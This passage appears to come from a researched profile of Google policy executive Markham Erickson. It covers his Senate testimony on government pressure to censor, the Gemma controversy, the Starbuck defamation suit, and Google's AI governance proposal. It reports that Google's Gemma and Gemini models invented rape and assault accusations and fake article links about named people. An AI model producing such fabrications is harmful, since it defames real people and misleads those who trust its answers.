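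He was more persuasive on search engines. The draft gave them nearly the same duties as social networks, though a search engine indexes trillions of pages that it does not host. Google would have to judge whether a page could have a "material negative psychological impact" on a child. Erickson's example was the "Falling Man" photograph from the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many people first considered the photograph harmful and later valued it as a historical record. He had made a related objection ten years earlier, warning that SOPA would undermine a system in which companies did not have to monitor their users.

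Baroness Kidron, a member of the committee, raised the opposite problem. Witnesses had told the committee that a search for ways to kill oneself returned about 139,000 pages, as she recalled. Erickson said that Google worked with the British charities Samaritans and Shout to put sources of help at the top of such results. That helps a person in crisis but leaves the other pages in the index, which was Kidron's concern.

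### How the Centers of Excellence fit into Google

The group that Erickson leads dates from a reorganization by Karan Bhatia, who came to Google from General Electric in 2018 to run its policy work worldwide. Google was then facing investigations and threats of regulation in several countries. In September 2018, senators left an empty chair for the company at a hearing on election integrity because it would not send a top executive.

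Bhatia announced the changes in an early 2019 email to employees, which Axios obtained. He renamed the Public Policy unit Government Affairs and Public Policy, and wrote that it would pay more attention to the officials who regulate technology. He also enlarged a central group for issues that cut across countries and products, such as privacy and antitrust, and put Miller in charge of it.

Reuters' *Google policy head retools team for global lobbying push* (2019), based on accounts from people familiar with the changes, described this group as a set of "centres of excellence", each with its own issue. Regional teams had previously drawn up their own proposals on the same problem, with little coordination. Bhatia moved that work to the center and divided the unit's staff into three main kinds of team:

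- Subject experts develop the company's position on an issue such as data privacy, competition law or economic policy.
- Regional teams spend more of their time with lawmakers and regulators in their part of the world.
- Product teams pass on what the unit learns to businesses such as YouTube and Google Cloud.

If a government proposed a privacy law, for example, the privacy experts would work out Google's position and the regional team would take it to the ministers responsible. This should stop the company from contradicting itself in different countries. But its positions could suit local conditions less well, because the people who know a country best no longer write them.

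The division is not strict in practice. The résumé of Van Dyke, a Google policy director, lists a job as US competition policy lead in the "Global Centers of Excellence" from November 2019. The job included the work expected of an expert, such as analyzing federal and state bills and advising the company on its positions, but also meeting officials, think tanks and trade associations. A later post as director of global competition policy involved representing Google in 16 countries. Erickson's appearance in Parliament was also work that a regional team might have done.

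The centers' subjects now include cybersecurity, privacy, content regulation and emerging technology such as AI, according to *Speaker*, an undated biography from Singapore International Cyber Week. Neither that biography nor the one from CNAS gives the number of staff or centers.

Erickson's job title can make his rank seem higher than it is. The British committee called him vice president, government affairs and public policy, and the Partnership for Public Service's *Karan Bhatia* gives Bhatia the same title. But Bhatia heads the whole unit, which deals with governments in the United States and more than 100 other countries. Miller reported to Bhatia while supervising the centers in 2019, so Erickson presumably does too.

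Kent Walker has a wider role, advising Google's board and management on law, policy and relations with governments. An undated announcement by TechNet, a technology trade group, gave his title as senior vice president for global affairs and chief legal officer, which may since have changed. In January 2026, Google chose John Connell, previously chief of staff to Senator Todd Young, to lead the unit's work in the United States and Canada, as Axios' *Google taps Sen. Todd Young chief for top government affairs role* reported. Connell succeeded Mark Isakowitz, who held the post from 2019 to 2025.

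| Person | Responsibility at Google | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kent Walker | Global affairs and legal matters | Undated |
| Karan Bhatia | Government affairs and public policy worldwide | January 2026 |
| John Connell | Government affairs and public policy in the US and Canada | January 2026 |
| Markham Erickson | Centers of Excellence | October 2025 |

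## Testimony to the Senate in October 2025 and Google's positions on AI

On 29 October 2025 Erickson testified to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation about jawboning, in this case informal pressure by officials on private companies to remove or restrict speech. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, believed that the Biden administration had pushed Google and Meta into censoring Americans. He wanted the companies to admit it, and he was drafting a bill that would let people sue the government over such pressure. Earlier that month he had held a hearing with users whose accounts or posts had been affected. The 29 October hearing was the second in the series and the first with executives from Google and Meta (Lima-Strong 2025, in *Transcript*).

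Neil Potts, a vice president for public policy, appeared for Meta. The other two witnesses came from advocacy groups. Will Creeley was legal director of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech organization, and Harold Feld was senior vice president of Public Knowledge, which had once belonged to Erickson's Open Internet Coalition.

Creeley explained that the companies' own account mattered so much because usually only the government and the platforms know what passed between them. Supreme Court rulings going back to 1963 allow officials to try to persuade a private company to suppress speech, but not to coerce it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), however, the Court ruled that people who blamed the Biden administration for the removal of their posts could not sue, because they had not shown clearly enough that government pressure was the cause. Google would supply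 that missing evidence if it said it had given in to pressure, but would have to take responsibility for the removals if it said it had decided for itself.

### Independence as a defense

In his written testimony, Erickson acknowledged that Biden administration officials had pressed YouTube to remove some material about COVID-19, but wrote that Google had made its own decisions and rejected suggestions that did not fit its policies. He said the company was just as independent of the Trump administration.

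His main evidence was Google's experience in Russia, where the authorities ordered YouTube to take down political videos critical of the government. Google refused. The authorities threatened its employees and fined the company, and media outlets aligned with the Kremlin sued Google to make it carry their content. The fines forced Google out of the Russian market and now exceed the world's GDP. Google then won a ruling against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights, and won court cases in Britain and the United States to stop the outlets from collecting the fines there.

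This is good evidence that Google will accept heavy losses before it removes lawful criticism of a government. It is weaker evidence of how Google responded to Washington during the pandemic, when it also looked to the government for expertise. Erickson told Senator Deb Fischer that the company felt a responsibility to meet the government's scientific and health experts, starting under President Trump. Officials can influence a company by persuading it to adopt a stricter policy, and every removal under that policy will then look like the company's own decision. Erickson gave no example of a COVID-19 request that Google turned down.

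Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican who had brought the *Murthy* case as his state's attorney general, told Erickson that either the White House had caused YouTube to ban Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and the commentator Dan Bongino, or Google had chosen to ban them. Erickson said he was not familiar with those cases.

### Cruz asks for regret

Cruz asked both executives whether their companies regretted their conduct. Potts said Meta had made its own choices but regretted not speaking out more forcefully against the administration. Erickson described how Google's trust and safety teams review the content that people flag. Cruz then turned to a video showing both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump claiming election fraud. YouTube had deleted the video and given its creator a strike, a step toward closing the channel. YouTube later restored the video but did not let it earn money.

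Erickson agreed that a presidential candidate's claim of fraud was news. He explained that after the states certified the 2020 election, YouTube began removing claims that widespread fraud, errors or glitches had affected it. He said YouTube dropped this policy once it judged that the risk of "real-world harm" had passed. Cruz replied that candidates of both parties often litigate fraud claims after certification. He asked whether Google thought a certified election could never have involved fraud, and Erickson said no. Erickson also said that Google makes mistakes. Cruz twice told him to name one, and Erickson went back to the reasons for the policy.

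A policy against misleading voters about the 2020 election was a poor reason to delete a record of what politicians in both parties had said. YouTube's reversal suggests it came to agree. Erickson could have conceded this removal and still defended the policy. He was more willing to admit a fault in a product. When Schmitt asked why Google's AI model Gemini had produced an image of a Black George Washington, Erickson called it a mistake in an early version and said Google had withdrawn the feature until it was satisfied with the fix.

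In his opening statement, Erickson had said that Google had policies against content it considered "illegal, offensive, or dangerous". Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, objected that offensiveness is subjective and that the First Amendment protects offensive speech. Erickson answered that Google had resisted attempts to make it take down content that was merely offensive, which was hard to reconcile with his opening statement.

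Near the end of the hearing, Cruz asked whether the Biden administration could have hurt Google. Erickson first declined to discuss a hypothetical, then said yes, though he did not say that anyone had threatened to. The answer helped Cruz because Feld had told the committee that pressure becomes coercion only if the official has real power to punish or reward the company and there is enough evidence that the official intended to use it. When questioned by Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, Erickson said he knew of no Biden official who had threatened to prosecute Google over its search results or to prosecute its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Markey contrasted this with Trump, who in 2024 had called for Google's prosecution "at maximum levels".

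### The Trump settlement and the Cruz bill

Democrats on the committee thought the current administration was the more serious problem. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico asked Erickson to confirm that YouTube had paid $24.5 million, most of it for a new White House ballroom, to settle a lawsuit by Trump. Trump had sued in 2021 over the suspension of his account after the attack on the Capitol. Luján quoted Trump's lawyers as saying that his reelection had made the difference. Erickson confirmed the settlement and said the figure was about right.

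Markey asked what Google was getting in return for the settlement, a $1 million gift to Trump's inauguration, and a recent donation to the ballroom. Erickson said Google had given to the last several inaugurations and Trump's lawyer had asked for the settlement money to go to a nonprofit of his choosing. Google had admitted no wrongdoing and had not changed its products or policies. Erickson did not address the separate ballroom donation or explain why Google had paid to end a case that had sat in the courts for four years, which was the senators' main reason for suspecting pressure.

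Cruz and Erickson did agree on legislation. In his written testimony, Erickson supported "in principle" some recommendations in a committee staff report and welcomed a law to make the government's dealings with companies more transparent. At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked the witnesses whether they supported the approach of his own bill, which would require disclosure when federal officials urge a company to censor and would let people sue the government for censoring them. He acknowledged that everyone would want to see the text first. Erickson, Potts and Feld all said they supported the approach.

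This went further than the written testimony, because it included the right to sue. It was also an easy position for Google to take, because the duties would fall on officials and the company already publishes a report twice a year on government requests to remove content. Feld had warned that a badly drafted law could interfere with legitimate contacts between governments and companies. Google relies on such contacts when it refers terrorism, planned shootings and child exploitation to law enforcement.

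### Gemma's false accusations

The exchange with the longest aftermath was about Gemma, Google's family of downloadable AI models, rather than jawboning. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had co-sponsored SOPA in the House, said that Gemma had falsely described the conservative activist Robby Starbuck as accused of child rape. When asked whether Blackburn had publicly defended him, Gemma answered that she had and supplied links to articles that did not exist. Starbuck had sued Google over similar statements a week before the hearing.

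Erickson first said that Google trains its models on publicly available information. Blackburn interrupted to say that the stories were not public information, because Gemma had made them up. He replied, "it's well known that LLMs will hallucinate", meaning that large language models sometimes present false statements as fact. These models generate text that fits the patterns in their training data, and without an outside source to check, they can produce an invented accusation as fluently as a real one. Erickson said that Google was working hard to reduce hallucinations, that he did not know these examples and that the company would follow up. Blackburn told him to shut the model down.

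His answer was accurate but did not explain why Google had released a model that failed in this way. It also left open whether Google could have avoided the error, since some models hallucinate less than others.

Blackburn wrote to Pichai the next day with a worse example. When asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, Gemma had invented an accusation involving a state trooper during a 1987 campaign for the Tennessee Senate. Blackburn (2025) wrote that there had been no such accusation and no such person, and that the campaign had taken place in 1998. Gemma's links led to error pages and unrelated articles. She called this defamation, not a harmless hallucination, and part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. She gave Google until 6 November to explain the cause, its safeguards and its plans to remove the material. She also wrote that Erickson had called such failures unfortunate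 but expected, although at the hearing he had said only that they were a known issue.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its service for developers, within days. The company said it had built Gemma for developers and researchers, not for consumers or for answering factual questions (Nusca, 2025, *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*).

Blackburn rejected Google's reply in a second letter, which her office announced on 21 November. According to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Google had told her that hallucinations were unavoidable in all language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough. She replied that developers had already copied Gemma into hundreds of other applications, where Google could not withdraw it. She also argued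 that the error was not inevitable, because Gemini, Google's consumer product, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. She again demanded that Google shut its AI models down completely until it could control them.

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, defended Google in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI*. He reported that only the smallest model in the newest generation, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, gave the false answer. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a model with so few can run on a phone but stores much less knowledge than larger ones. Blackburn's figure of 200 million downloads covered every version of Gemma. The small model gave nearly identical answers when asked the same question about several Democratic senators.

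Castro's comparison with Democrats is the best available evidence on bias, and it counts against Blackburn. However, he did not publish the answers or say how many senators he meant, and the comparison covers only one question and does not explain the statements about Starbuck. His findings do support her view that the error was avoidable, since Google's larger models did not make it. That justifies warnings, or training small models to decline questions about named people, but not shutting down the models that answered correctly.

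### Starbuck's lawsuit

Starbuck filed his case in the Delaware Superior Court on 22 October 2025. He had first complained in December 2023, when Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him about it, then wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He sent Google's legal department two letters in the summer of 2025. He is suing over 22 later statements, dated from 14 August to 17 October 2025, including false claims that he had committed sexual assault, joined the Capitol riot and shot a man in the leg. Google had merged Bard into Gemini more than a year before the first of these statements, although Claims Journal (2026) described the suit as being about Bard.

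Google asked the court to dismiss the case on 17 November. It argued that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*). Starbuck's lawyer said this was false and blamed the victim.

Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026, and it can now proceed to discovery, in which each side has to produce evidence. No source gives a trial date or reports an appeal. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, accepted Starbuck's allegations as true for the time being, as Delaware law requires, and asked only whether he could conceivably win. She considered three issues:

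- **Publication.** Starbuck had to allege that other people received the statements. He said that two people had asked him about such claims, and that Google's AI had itself admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was relying on a system he called unreliable. Adams thought it at least possible that the admission was true.
- **Actual malice.** A public figure must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Adams reasoned that Starbuck's letters might have identified the same false claims and reached the people responsible, who then did nothing.
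- **Damages.** Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, required him to plead actual harm. Adams found his account of emotional distress sufficient under either state's law.

The ruling gives little indication of who will win. The figure of 2.8 million users is doubtful because a chatbot usually has no access to records of other people's conversations and can invent numbers as well as accusations. Google also assumed, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that question.

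Erickson's remark that models are known to hallucinate probably helps Starbuck little. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia case that Google cited, the plaintiff argued that OpenAI was at fault because it knew its model could hallucinate, but lost. Starbuck's better argument is that he told Google about particular falsehoods and it failed to stop them. Adams distinguished the Georgia case partly for that reason and partly because the court there had ruled after discovery. She put off considering Google's warnings to users, though similar warnings had counted in OpenAI's favor.

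Google also lacks a defense that internet companies have long relied on. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects them from liability for what their users post, but not for what their own AI generates, according to Volokh and Bambauer in *Can AI Libel You?*.

### Erickson's remarks on AI and Google's policy paper

Erickson's Senate testimony on AI was mostly about its benefits. About half of his seven-page written testimony described Google's scientific work, though the hearing was about censorship. He wrote that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had saved at least 400 million years of research and was helping three million scientists. That figure equals two years for each of the 200 million proteins whose shapes AlphaFold has predicted. Scientists would never have studied most of those proteins in the laboratory, so it is a better measure of scale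 than of time saved. Erickson also cited flood forecasts covering areas where 460 million people live and monsoon forecasts that reached 38 million Indian farmers in 2025.

Erickson has also spoken about AI and publishers, who fear losing readers when Google answers a question itself. In September 2025 he told The Verge that users increasingly wanted "contextual answers and summaries", but that Google would keep providing links because it wanted a healthy ecosystem, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2025). He took a similar position in *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, an article under his name, where he called publishers and creators the backbone of the web. At the Senate hearing, Maria Cantwell of Washington asked whether the decline of newspapers would leave AI with less reliable information to draw on. Erickson replied by describing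 the older search business, saying Google had sent readers to publishers free of charge for 25 years, although Cantwell had asked about what would replace that business.

In June 2026, Google set out a much broader position in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. Google published the paper in its own name, and no source attributes it to Erickson. Google proposed separate rules for the most advanced "frontier" models and for AI in everyday use.

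For frontier models, Google wants Congress and the administration to consider a new regulator that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. The proposal is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the SEC. A developer would have to join if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That threshold would apply until experts could replace it with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each developer would publish a safety framework, hire independent auditors every year to check that it was following the framework, and confirm its compliance before releasing a new model. Once the regulator had agreed on technical standards, auditors could also examine the models themselves.

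For everyday AI, Google would mostly apply or amend existing law, on the principle that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it. It also proposed some new federal requirements, including watermarks on AI-generated content and rules for how chatbots respond to children and to questions about self-harm. The small Gemma model falls far below the frontier threshold, so existing defamation law would still govern false accusations like those against Blackburn. Google is arguing in Delaware that Starbuck has no claim under that law.

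The proposal gives the companies too much influence over their own regulator. They would pay for it, hold some of its board seats, and be able to respond to an auditor's findings before the report was final. The final reports would go to the regulator in confidence. Google has good reasons for some secrecy, since a report could reveal security weaknesses, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the regulator was being lenient. The American Medical Association, one of Google's precedents, is also a poor fit because it represents doctors, while state medical boards license and discipline them.
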